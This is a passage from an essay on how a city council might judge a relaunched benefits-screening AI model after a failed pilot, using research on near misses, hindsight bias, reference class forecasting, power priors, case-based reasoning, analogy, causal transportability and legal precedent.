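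March and colleagues judged such methods by their reliability and validity, which mean roughly whether people come to share an interpretation of events and whether that interpretation is correct. A council can easily achieve reliability without validity. Its members may all agree on a vivid account of why the pilot failed, but that account is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on other cases.

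### How people misread outcomes

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck played a large part. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions of the story, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

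In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people choose to do. In one experiment, students ran a simulated vehicle's daily operations and saw estimates of the risk of wheel damage. All saw data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

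This could be reasonable, since each avoided failure gives users slightly more evidence that the system is safe. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes such choices to neglect of the base rate (how often failures happen in general). In this account, people neglect the base rate more when they concentrate on the details of the particular case.

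Expertise does not seem to stop people from feeling safer after a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research in which both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. At NASA, foam had broken off during several launches without causing a disaster before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes these launches as near misses that succeeded through good luck.

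But near misses do not always make people careless. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran threatened later that year. The study found no sign that the false alarm over Bertha had led people to ignore the warning about Fran. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more inclined to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. So the wording of a pilot report may matter a great deal. The same trial could be reported as "the panel prevented all 48 wrongful investigations" or as "the model wrongly flagged 48 people before the panel stepped in".

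Knowing about a failure distorts judgment in the other direction. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war with four possible endings. He told some of them that a particular ending had happened, and asked them to judge how likely each ending had been. People generally rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated a related effect, outcome bias. Their participants thought worse of a doctor's decision to operate when the patient died than when the patient survived, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes later research that found signs of outcome bias in how pilots judge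 close calls.

Hindsight bias can make a failed institution look more careless than it was. Sandman, in *Interpreting near misses*, links it to how experts, officials and journalists look for precursors after every serious accident, which they will usually find. According to Carroll, a typical nuclear plant formally identifies more than 2,000 problems a year, so an investigator could find an ignored warning after almost any accident. To judge whether the warning was informative, the investigator would need to know how often similar warnings had not been followed by an accident.

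A council could reduce both biases by asking some reviewers to assess the first model's design and oversight before they learn the pilot's results. If the safeguards look adequate to them, the failure is still evidence that something was wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the city was careless. They could also review the new system without knowing that its trial was clean.

### Whether organisations learn from failure

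Supporters of a restarted system often argue that the failure itself taught the institution to do better. The best-known statistical support is a 2010 study by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, which found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes. It also found that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly, according to the research review in Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. Studies of airlines and mining companies also support the argument, suggesting that more severe failures give organisations a stronger push to learn.

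The launch study supports the general idea that failure can lead to improvement, but it applies only partly to AI systems. A failed rocket launch is obvious, expensive and usually investigated, while a wrongful benefits investigation can easily go unrecorded. The study also describes an average tendency, which is a poor substitute for evidence that a particular city has learned from its failures.

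Research inside companies has been less encouraging. In a 2005 study of 14 failures at a large European telecommunications company, Philippe Baumard and William Starbuck found that the company had learned little from them. Managers tended to blame the large failures on unusual events outside the company's control. If that is common, institutions may be quickest to explain away their most serious failures by saying that the circumstances were different.

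Lessons can also fade. NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia 17 years later, and official reports found that both accidents were preventable and had organisational causes. Liu and Triantis built a simulation of how this might happen. In their model, a serious error draws attention to safety, and the organisation's knowledge gradually grows while attention exceeds it. As attention declines, knowledge does too, and errors become more likely again. The model combines ideas from earlier research and has not been fitted to new data, so a city cannot use it to estimate how quickly lessons fade. It does suggest that reforms from several years ago are worth checking again, especially if the staff who made them have left or the monitoring budget has shrunk.

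## Which past cases should a new system be compared with?

The council in the benefits example has only 200 cases from its failed pilot and 20 from its trial of the new model and panel. It could add records from other cities that have run screening models, but the failure rate it calculates will depend on which of those systems it counts as similar to its own.

### One system, several failure rates

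Suppose the council counts a system as a failure if the city using it withdrew it within two years. The council collects records on three overlapping groups of public-sector systems.

| Group | Systems | Withdrawals | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that screen benefit claims | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Models whose flags a person reviews | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Systems relaunched after a failed pilot | 10 | 3 | 30% |

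The council's new system screens benefit claims, has a review panel and follows a failed pilot, so it belongs to all three groups. Its chance of failure could be 50, 20 or 30 percent, depending on the group, and the table doesn't show which figure to use.

Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, adapt a definition from a 2007 article by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Under that definition, the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes that have different rates and neither class contains the other. Using the narrowest class would avoid this conflict, but here that class is relaunched benefits models with a review panel, and the council's system may be the only one. A wider class contains more data, but there are many ways to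 widen it.

Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a puzzle about a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the 10 former boy scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99 percent based on all spectators, 10 percent based on former scouts and 33 percent based on Canadians. The rates alone don't show whether he paid, but in this version of the puzzle the counts do. Nine former scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers if nobody were counted twice. Only 10 people paid, so one of them must be both a former scout and a Canadian, and that is Alfred. A council should therefore ask other cities for their lists of cases as well as their summary rates.

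The problem is less serious for anyone who makes many forecasts. Suppose a national regulator has two rules for forecasting how many of the same 100 deployments will fail. A rule based on the type of system predicts 50 failures, and a rule based on the type of oversight predicts 20. If 22 fail, the regulator has good evidence against the first rule and can correct it. Roth and Tolbert prove that two models cannot keep disagreeing on a large share of cases and both stay consistent with the data, because the cases on which they disagree show that at least one is wrong. The council can use this method to choose between two screening models by investigating a sample of the claims they score differently. It cannot use the method on its own decision to deploy, because it makes that decision only once.

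### The outside view

People planning a project tend to forecast from its details, such as the schedule and the team's skills. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the inside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that it makes forecasts too optimistic, because people treat their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The outside view starts from the record of similar projects.

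In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman compares this to guessing a woman's height. If we know only which city she lives in, we should guess the average for women there. If we then learn that her son starts at center for his high school basketball team, we should guess higher. Similarly, the council could start from the failure rate of screening models and then adjust for its review panel. Kahneman also describes an outside-view forecast for one of his own projects that proved remarkably accurate. He calls the accuracy a fluke and says it is no evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies.

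The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg helped turn this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. He describes its first practical use, on British transport projects including the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail. A planner chooses a class of finished projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and decides where the new project probably falls in it. For example, if one project in five went more than 40 percent over its cost estimate, a planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget should add 40 percent to the estimate.

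Britain made reference class forecasting mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun fell from 38 percent before the change to 5 percent after it. British projects also beat their target for the probability of finishing within budget by 12 percent, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the method, missed theirs by 17 percent. Using real project data, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration better than the most common traditional methods.

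The British result probably overstates the benefit. The government no longer had records of the older projects, so Park took the 38 percent from an earlier Treasury review of large public procurements and compared it with newly collected data. The method also raises budgets, which makes a project less likely to exceed its budget even if it costs just as much. Park acknowledges that generous budgets may encourage spending, and that planners may lower their first estimates if they expect someone to adjust them upwards. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, disputes the method's accuracy altogether. The evidence still favours checking a plan against past projects, but it comes from construction budgets, and forecasts of AI failures might not improve as much.

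Supporters of a new system may reply that it has no real predecessors. *The uniqueness trap* draws on research covering more than 1,300 projects and concludes that few, if any, were unique. Planners have a reason to claim otherwise, since projects that seem new are more likely to win support. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a sample of 219 projects, those whose managers saw them as more unusual tended to perform worse. Perhaps the managers ignored useful lessons, or perhaps hard projects both seem more unusual and perform worse.

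*The uniqueness trap* suggests that planners who cannot find a comparable project break their own into parts that have precedents. The council might find no other city with its combination of model and panel, but it could look separately at how often similar models flag the wrong people and how often similar panels catch the mistakes. It would need to be careful combining the two rates, because a panel may miss the errors a model makes most often.

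### Choosing the class that suits the argument

People can abuse the outside view by choosing the comparison group that supports their position. A critic of the council's system can cite the 50 percent failure rate of benefits models, and a supporter can cite the 20 percent rate of models with human review. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, describes the same practice in the American debate over military intervention in Bosnia. Supporters cited the Gulf War, which they considered a success, because both were local conflicts after the Cold War. Opponents cited Vietnam because people had called both interventions peacekeeping missions.

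The choice of comparison cases also matters in budgeting. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared information technology projects with 22 other project types and found that IT costs were riskier, mainly because of a greater risk of extreme overruns. A city that budgets for a screening model as an ordinary public project would therefore underestimate the cost risk.

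Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagree about how well reference class forecasting works when people want to mislead. According to Park, Flyvbjerg sees little potential for it where politics is the main cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman thinks it can reduce deliberate bias as well as honest optimism, as long as an independent agency checks the forecasts. Park's results lend some support to Kahneman's view, since they come from public projects whose sponsors had reasons to understate costs. But the British government required the method and provided the reference classes. If a supplier can choose its own reference class, Flyvbjerg's doubt seems justified.

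People can abuse the choice of reference class, but the inside view gives them even more freedom to tell a favourable story, so the abuse is not a good reason to return to it. A reference class at least has a list of members, so an opponent can propose others and recalculate the rate.

### Giving past data partial weight

Statisticians have ways to give an earlier case partial weight, whereas much of the argument over precedent assumes that a case either counts or does not. Ibrahim (2023) writes in *The Scale Transformed Power Prior with Applications to Studies with Different Endpoints* that no two studies will ever be identical, but old data can still be useful to a new study.

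Ignoring old data would be wasteful, as an example from medical research shows. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) discusses an experiment in which four of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a certain tumour, compared with none of 50 unexposed animals. Chance could explain a difference that small, but the four cases become much more suspicious if a long series of earlier experiments shows that unexposed animals almost never develop this tumour.

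Partial pooling is one way to combine records from several systems. It assumes that each system has its own error rate, but the rates of similar systems come from a common distribution. An analyst estimates that distribution from all the systems and then moves each system's estimate towards the group average. The estimate moves further if the system has few cases or if the systems in the group have similar rates.

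Suppose screening models in other cities wrongly flag 8 percent of claimants on average. If their rates are all within a point or two of each other, the group's record might count for 500 of the council's own cases. After a trial of 20 cases with no wrongful flags, the estimate for the council's system would be (0.08 × 500 + 0) / (500 + 20), or 7.7 percent. If the rates vary more, by about four points, the group's record might count for only 50 cases, and the same trial would give an estimate of 5.7 percent. With that lower weight, a trial of 200 cases with no wrongful flags would give 1.6 percent.

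Engineers use a version of this approach to assess safety systems in nuclear plants. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) identifies two drawbacks. The assessor must put numbers on beliefs about how the failure rates of several systems are distributed, which few people can do well. The older systems must also be comparable with the new one, which is often hard to show for software. And if the council has only one earlier model, it cannot learn from the data how much such models vary.

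Ibrahim and Chen's power prior works even with a single earlier study. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what an analyst believes before seeing the new data. To build one from an earlier study, the analyst works out how probable the old results would be at each possible error rate (the likelihood) and raises this to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

prior after old data ∝ (likelihood of old data)ᵃ × starting prior

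The old data count fully when *a* is 1 and not at all when it is 0. For simple counts of errors, raising the likelihood to the power *a* is the same as multiplying the old counts by *a*. If *a* is 0.1, the council's pilot would count as two errors in 20 cases.

Suppose the council starts with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This has the same effect on the estimate as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct decision. After the trial of 20 cases with no errors, the estimated error rate is (1 + 20*a*) / (22 + 200*a*).

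| Weight on the pilot | The pilot counts as | Estimated error rate | Chance that the true rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 errors in 200 | 9.5% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 10 errors in 100 | 9.0% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 2 errors in 20 | 7.1% | 21% |
| 0 | Nothing | 4.5% | 11% |

Halving the pilot's weight hardly changes the estimate, because half the pilot is still five times as large as the trial. Supporters who grant that the old model is even slightly relevant therefore accept a considerably higher error estimate. Critics have reason to be cautious about the 4.5 percent in the bottom row, because the trial had no errors and the figure comes entirely from the starting prior. Another common prior, which adds half an error and half a correct decision, would give 2.4 percent. With the pilot at full weight, the same change would only lower the estimate from 9.5 to 9.3 percent.

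Giving an old system's record full weight can be incautious, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using beliefs about an old system as the prior for its replacement can make the replacement look too reliable after a clean trial. Suppose the old system's error rate was either 1 or 50 percent, with equal probability. A system with a 50 percent error rate would almost never get through 20 cases without an error, so the expected error rate after a clean trial would be 1 percent. Suppose engineers then improve the system, so that its error rate is either 1 or 10 percent, again with equal probability. A system with a 10 percent error rate would pass the same trial 12 percent of the time, so the expected rate after a clean trial is 2.2 percent, higher than before because the improvement made a bad system harder to detect.

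### Who sets the weight?

A supplier would like the weight on a failed pilot to be 0, and an opponent would like it to be 1. The council could ask someone with no stake in the result to set the weight, but it may not need an exact figure. If caseworkers wrongly flag 8 percent of claimants without a model, the new system's estimated error rate is lower than theirs only if the pilot's weight is below 0.19. The two sides then only have to argue about whether the weight should be below 0.19. Someone who thinks the new model is mostly the old one with a new threshold would probably set it higher.

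The data can also help to set the weight given to old data. Ibrahim and Chen treat the weight as unknown, give it a prior of its own, and let the old and new results jointly revise it. They tried this on a trial of the drug zidovudine in 183 patients with inherited clotting disorders, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as the old data. They used five different priors for the weight, and its average after seeing the data ranged from 0.02 to 0.53. Only the prior that most favoured the old trial gave a 95 percent interval for the drug's effect that excluded zero. An analyst who reported only that version could have announced a clear benefit. Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying several priors, including ones that give the old data little weight and ones that give them a lot.

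The council can't learn much about the weight from such a small trial. With the uniform starting prior, the probability of 20 clean cases is between 12.3 and 12.5 percent whether the pilot's weight is 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The council would learn much more from a longer trial, since 200 clean cases would be over 2,000 times as probable at a weight of 0.1 as at a weight of 1. Until then, the weight will mostly reflect someone's judgment about how similar the two systems are, and that person should explain it.

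Each past study can have its own weight. The council might give its own pilot a weight of 0.5 and Amsterdam's 0.1, since Amsterdam used a different model on different claimants. *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Linear Models with Historical Data* (2026) is the manual for a software package that includes partial pooling and several versions of the power prior, so the council's analysts would not have to write their own code.

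### Weighing past decisions by similarity

The power prior estimates an error rate, but the council has to choose between actions. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed a theory of how people use past cases to do this, called case-based decision theory. A case consists of a problem, the action someone took and the result. To evaluate an action, the decision maker recalls the cases in which someone took it, multiplies the value of each result by the similarity of that problem to the present one, and adds up the products:

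value of an action = sum of (similarity × value of result)

Suppose the council knows of three cities that deployed a screening model. The first wrongly investigated hundreds of families, and the council values that result at −10 and the city's similarity at 0.6. The second saved some staff time (+4, similarity 0.5), and the third found many overpayments without serious errors (+6, similarity 0.3). Multiplying each value by its similarity and adding the results gives deployment a value of −6 + 2 + 1.8, or −2.2. If supporters persuade the council to lower the first city's similarity to 0.3, the value rises to +0.8. Two sides that agree on every fact about the three cities can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they judge similarity differently.

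The theory describes how people often reason, and Gilboa and Schmeidler think this reasoning can also be sensible when nobody can list all the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Their example in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* is a couple hiring a nanny. The couple cannot imagine everything that might go wrong, but they can ask for references and give more weight to families like their own. Their decision also depends on which references they receive. In the theory, a case that nobody recalls has a similarity of zero, so a failure that a city kept secret has no effect on the decision about a new system.

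The original version of case-based decision theory gives a value of zero to any action that nobody has tried. A screening model with a new kind of review panel would therefore be valued at zero, however badly similar models had performed. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) corrects this by letting an untried action inherit some of the record of similar ones. It also compares actions together with their settings. Driving on the left in New York, for example, is more like driving on the right in London than driving on the left in London, because the first two both go against traffic. For the same reason, copying a successful city's flagging threshold could be a mistake if the claimants there are very different.

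### Learning which features matter

Decision makers can also use past cases to learn which features make two cases similar. *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019) studies a method that gives each feature a weight and predicts a case's result from those of similar cases. To test a set of weights, an analyst leaves out one past case, predicts its result from the others, and repeats this for every case. The best weights minimize the average squared error plus a penalty for each feature they use.

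Argenziano and Gilboa proved that with many cases and few features, people who use this method will almost always settle on the same features and make similar predictions. With many features and few cases, several sets of weights that rely on different features are usually equally good. Their examples are boiling water, which anyone can test repeatedly under a few conditions, and revolutions, which are rare and have many possible causes. Failures of public AI systems are more like revolutions, so experts who have the same records and reason well may still disagree about which cases are similar.

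A single new case can also change how people see the old ones. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue in *Learning What is Similar* that a precedent affects beliefs both by adding to the count of cases and by changing which features seem important. If investigators conclude that a model failed because its designers trained it on old investigation files, a council will look more closely at the training data of every other model it knows about. That is reasonable if the investigators were right about the cause, but if they were wrong, their mistake will distort the comparison with every other case.

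A few failures will usually share some features by chance, and adding successes for comparison does not remove the problem. If an analyst records 30 random yes-or-no features of six past systems, three that failed and three that worked, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one feature perfectly separates the failures from the successes. The analyst may then invent a plausible reason why that feature matters.

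Leaving out one case at a time catches this mistake only if the analyst leaves the system out before choosing the feature. If the analyst first picks a feature that separates all six systems, it will also predict each left-out system correctly, and the test will look perfect. With one system left out, about two of 30 random features will separate the other five perfectly, and each has only an even chance of predicting the sixth. Even when done correctly, the test is weak with only six systems. It helps to start with a short list of features that people have some reason to think affect failure, and to check whether the resulting rule predicts a system that nobody had examined when they wrote it.

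The reference class should also be fixed in advance. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* explains that British transport planners have had a standard method since 2004. The update added much more data, but a planner who dislikes the forecast for one project cannot simply invent a new class for it. A class fixed in advance may still be a poor one, so it helps to report the rates for several reasonable classes. If the council would make the same decision at rates of 20, 30 and 50 percent, it does not have to choose between the classes.

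The council already knows that its 20-case trial found no errors, so it can no longer decide how much weight to give that trial without knowing the result. Before it starts a longer trial, it could still write down the weight it will give the result, the reference classes and the highest error rate it would accept.

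## What makes an earlier case similar enough to count?

People usually judge whether two cases are similar by listing what they have in common, but such a list may not help anyone predict whether the new model will fail. A critic of the council's new screening model might point out that it has the same supplier and software as a model that failed elsewhere, and serves a city of about the same size. A supporter might answer with an equally long list of differences, and both lists could be accurate.

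### Why counting likenesses fails

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance between two things makes a further resemblance more probable, unless we know the first to be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) argues that no simple rule of this kind can work, using an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Having the same colour, among swans, resembles having the same length, among lines, because in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this resemblance gives us no reason to conclude that lines of the same length do too.

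There is also no natural way to count similarities and differences. The critic can turn one similarity, "same supplier", into three by listing the same engineers, the same contract and the same support desk separately. The supporter can split differences in the same way.

A similarity between two cases can even weaken the argument from one to the other. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Those lakes resemble Mars today more than they resemble Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so the analogy gives more support to the idea that life existed on Mars back then. Similarly, suppose a model failed in a city where two caseworkers checked every flag. That failure gives more reason to worry about a city with one caseworker per flag than about another city with two, even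 though the city with two is more similar.

Cases that look quite different can still be alike in the way that matters. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A hiring tool and a benefits model have different users and data, but if designers trained both on records of whom staff used to reject or suspect, both may repeat the mistakes those staff made. However, a shared structure does not guarantee that an earlier case is similar enough to count.

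### A known link and no critical difference

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a different test in his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning* and summarises it in his encyclopedia entry on analogy. A good analogical argument needs a clear link in the earlier case between the shared features and the outcome, and some reason to think the same link could hold in the present case. The argument fails if there is a critical difference, meaning the present case lacks something the link depended on.

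Bartha illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so we might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but most of the differences don't matter. To assess the guess, we write out the proof for rectangles, list the assumptions it uses, and check whether any are known to fail in three dimensions.

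The council can treat a past failure in the same way. Suppose another city's model flagged too many people because its designers had trained it on old investigation files. If the council's model also learned from such files, it could flag too many people for the same reason, and the supplier's name and the size of the city are irrelevant. If its designers used a representative sample of claims, that is a critical difference for this failure. It may not be critical for another of that city's failures, such as unfair treatment of one group, which may have had a different cause. So the council has to ask whether two cases are similar with respect to a particular outcome, and it may get different answers for different outcomes.

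An earlier case can sometimes count as similar even when no known cause links it to the new one. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He suggested that lightning might also share a thirteenth, an attraction to pointed metal rods. He knew of no mechanism connecting this property to the other twelve, only that they went together in the laboratory, and he concluded that somebody should do the experiment. Likewise, if a supplier's models have failed in many cities, a council could become wary of that supplier before anyone knows why the models failed. Two or three failures, however, could easily be a coincidence.

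Franklin's conclusion was also modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion more probable from arguments that only show it deserves investigation. In 1934, the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails in a way he had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. The curled tails alone would not have justified skipping those tests. Many arguments from past AI failures likewise give good reason to test a new system, but not to reject it without a test.

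Bartha's conditions don't provide a way to recognise a critical difference. The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that no general rule can justify analogies, because each one depends on facts about its own subject. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark side of the moon's sunrise line, he inferred that there were mountains there. His inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on the earth, and counting other similarities would not have strengthened it. For an AI failure, the relevant facts are mostly about the causal pathway.

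### Comparing only the steps that might differ

Researchers who compare two causal pathways face a problem that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To conclude that a chemical causes cancer in people because it does so in rats, they need to know that it works the same way in both. But if they knew how it worked in people, they would not need the rat study. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way out in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

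Avoiding the problem by assuming that results carry over unless someone knows of a relevant difference makes inferences easiest to justify when people know least, because they then know of no differences. Trott points this out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. Critics make this assumption when they say that a new model will fail like the last one "unless you can show otherwise", as do supporters who say that a successful trial elsewhere will be repeated unless someone can show otherwise.

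In Steel's method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the whole causal pathway in the case they can study. They then compare the two cases only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. Late steps are especially useful to compare if every effect of the cause has to pass through them. If such a step looks the same in both cases, any earlier differences did not matter. A difference at that step means that something earlier must also differ, even if nobody has found it.

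His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on food. It caused liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the disease by itself. Deliberately exposing people would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice broke the poison down very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, a product of the poison bound to DNA in liver cells and caused a characteristic mutation, and the same mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, although they had not traced the whole process in a living person.

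A model that learned from training files scores each benefits claim, the system flags claims that score past a threshold, and a caseworker decides whether to investigate. The model's errors can lead to a wrongful investigation only by producing a flag, so the council could run its model on old claims that investigators have already cleared and count how many it flags. If it flags about as many as the failed model did, arguments about the supplier or the programming language are irrelevant. If it flags far fewer, some step before the flag must be different.

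Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, called Steel's account the best analysis yet of such inferences, but argued that it is close in spirit to older accounts based on analogy. Bartha and Steel do ask for much the same thing, though Steel adds advice about where to look.

The method has a limit that matters a great deal for new systems. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that people had already been exposed to aflatoxin and developed cancer, so researchers were explaining a past event. A policymaker usually wants to predict the effect of something nobody has yet tried in the new place. Khosrowi's example is a programme giving out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If a region has never had the nets, policymakers cannot learn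 from its statistics what people there will do with them.

He suggests testing parts of the pathway separately. Researchers can expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask residents and local experts what people would do with free nets. These answers are less reliable than measurements, because people may overestimate how well they will follow instructions or say what they think researchers want to hear. A council could similarly give caseworkers test files with false flags and ask what they would do.

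The circle is less of a problem for software than for poisons, because a city can run a model on old claims without harming anyone and may learn most of what it needs to know about the flags directly. The earlier failure is still useful for deciding what to test for. But a new system can also change the behaviour that a forecast relied on, and tests on old claims would not show this. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But landowners needed to harvest quickly between crops, so they began renting machines instead of hiring labourers. As a result, the customs that had tied richer and poorer villagers together broke down, which a correct description of the old village would not have predicted.

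### Correcting for a known difference

An earlier result can remain useful even when the new setting differs from the old one in a way that matters. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when an experimental result from one population can be carried over to another, which they call transportability. They observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing what might go wrong looks prudent, while stating what would have to be true for a result to carry over invites criticism. People arguing about precedent also tend to list differences, because that is easy. It is more useful to state which parts of the pathway to a failure would have to be the same for it to happen again.

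Their simplest example is a treatment that researchers have tested in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older on average. The causal diagram has three points, labelled treatment, outcome and age. Arrows run from treatment to outcome, from age to treatment because older people seek it more often, and from age to outcome because age affects how well people do. A small square with an arrow to age marks the difference between the two cities. No square points to the outcome, which represents the crucial assumption that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

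If that is right, researchers can reuse the Los Angeles results for each age group and simply weight them by New York's ages:

result in New York = sum over age groups of (result at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

Suppose another city's model wrongly flagged 20 percent of claimants with irregular wages and 5 percent of the rest. A third of its claimants had irregular wages, so its overall error rate was 10 percent. If 60 percent of the council's claimants have irregular wages, the same model would wrongly flag 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percent. If only 10 percent do, it would wrongly flag 6.5 percent. So even if a supporter is right that the council's claimants are different, that difference may be a reason to expect more errors.

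The right correction depends on why the cities differ, which may not be clear from the figures alone. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills have no effect on the outcome but tend to vary with age. No correction is needed if New Yorkers score differently only because they learn languages younger, but the Los Angeles result may not hold if they score differently because they are older. The scores could look identical in both situations. Similarly, the council's files might contain more wage corrections per claimant than the other city's because its claimants have less regular work, or just because its software logs more corrections. Someone has to find out which before adjusting anything.

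A feature that the system itself affects needs more care. In a hypothetical example from Pearl and Bareinboim, a drug trial finds that cholesterol is a good predictor of heart disease, and companies then start selling products to lower it. To reuse the old trial, researchers would, under certain assumptions, have to weight its results by the current cholesterol levels of people taking the drug. A screening model also changes caseworkers' workload, so the council would need to measure workload while the model is running, since today's figures describe an office without one.

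With a suitable diagram, researchers can use the method to determine, before collecting data, whether a result can carry over and what to measure in the new place. But if the two cities might differ at every step, the diagram has a square pointing at every feature, and a failure in one city provides no basis for calculating the failure rate in the other.

The method cannot show that the diagram is correct. Khosrowi warns that reweighting corrects only for differences in the mix of people, not for differences in how causes work. He gives the example of extra lessons, which might help pupils in one place but hurt them in another where classmates mock anyone who needs them. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would then make the forecast worse. If the council's model processes wage records differently from the earlier one, the 20 and 5 percent in the calculation above no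 longer apply.

### How courts follow and distinguish

Courts have argued about similarity for centuries, and common law systems such as those of England and the United States have strict conventions for it. In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), the American legal scholar Edward Levi described how a judge notices a similarity between two cases, states the rule implied by the first, and applies it to the second. Levi saw that the rule changes as judges apply it, because each new case affects which similarities they consider important.

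Whether an earlier case counts as similar depends heavily on how broadly it is described. In 1932, Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a dead snail in it. A later judge could read this as a decision about drinks, about things people consume, or about any product that could injure someone if its maker was careless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the court's own reasoning usually helps settle how broadly to read a decision. Courts later extended the 1932 decision to an engineering firm whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. They did not extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

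Lifts and cranes have more in common with each other than either has with ginger beer, but the relevant similarity was whether the injured person had a chance to discover the danger, since that was part of the reason for making the manufacturer liable. Another American legal scholar, Frederick Schauer, made the general point in his article *Precedent* (1987) that no two events are identical, so a precedent can guide people only if they have some standard for deciding which likenesses are relevant.

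When a binding precedent covers the facts of a new case, a court must either follow it or distinguish it by identifying a difference that justifies another result. The new ruling may be narrower than the old one, but it must still be consistent with the earlier result. The court also may not distinguish the new case by a feature that the earlier case shared, because that would imply that the earlier court weighed the reasons wrongly.

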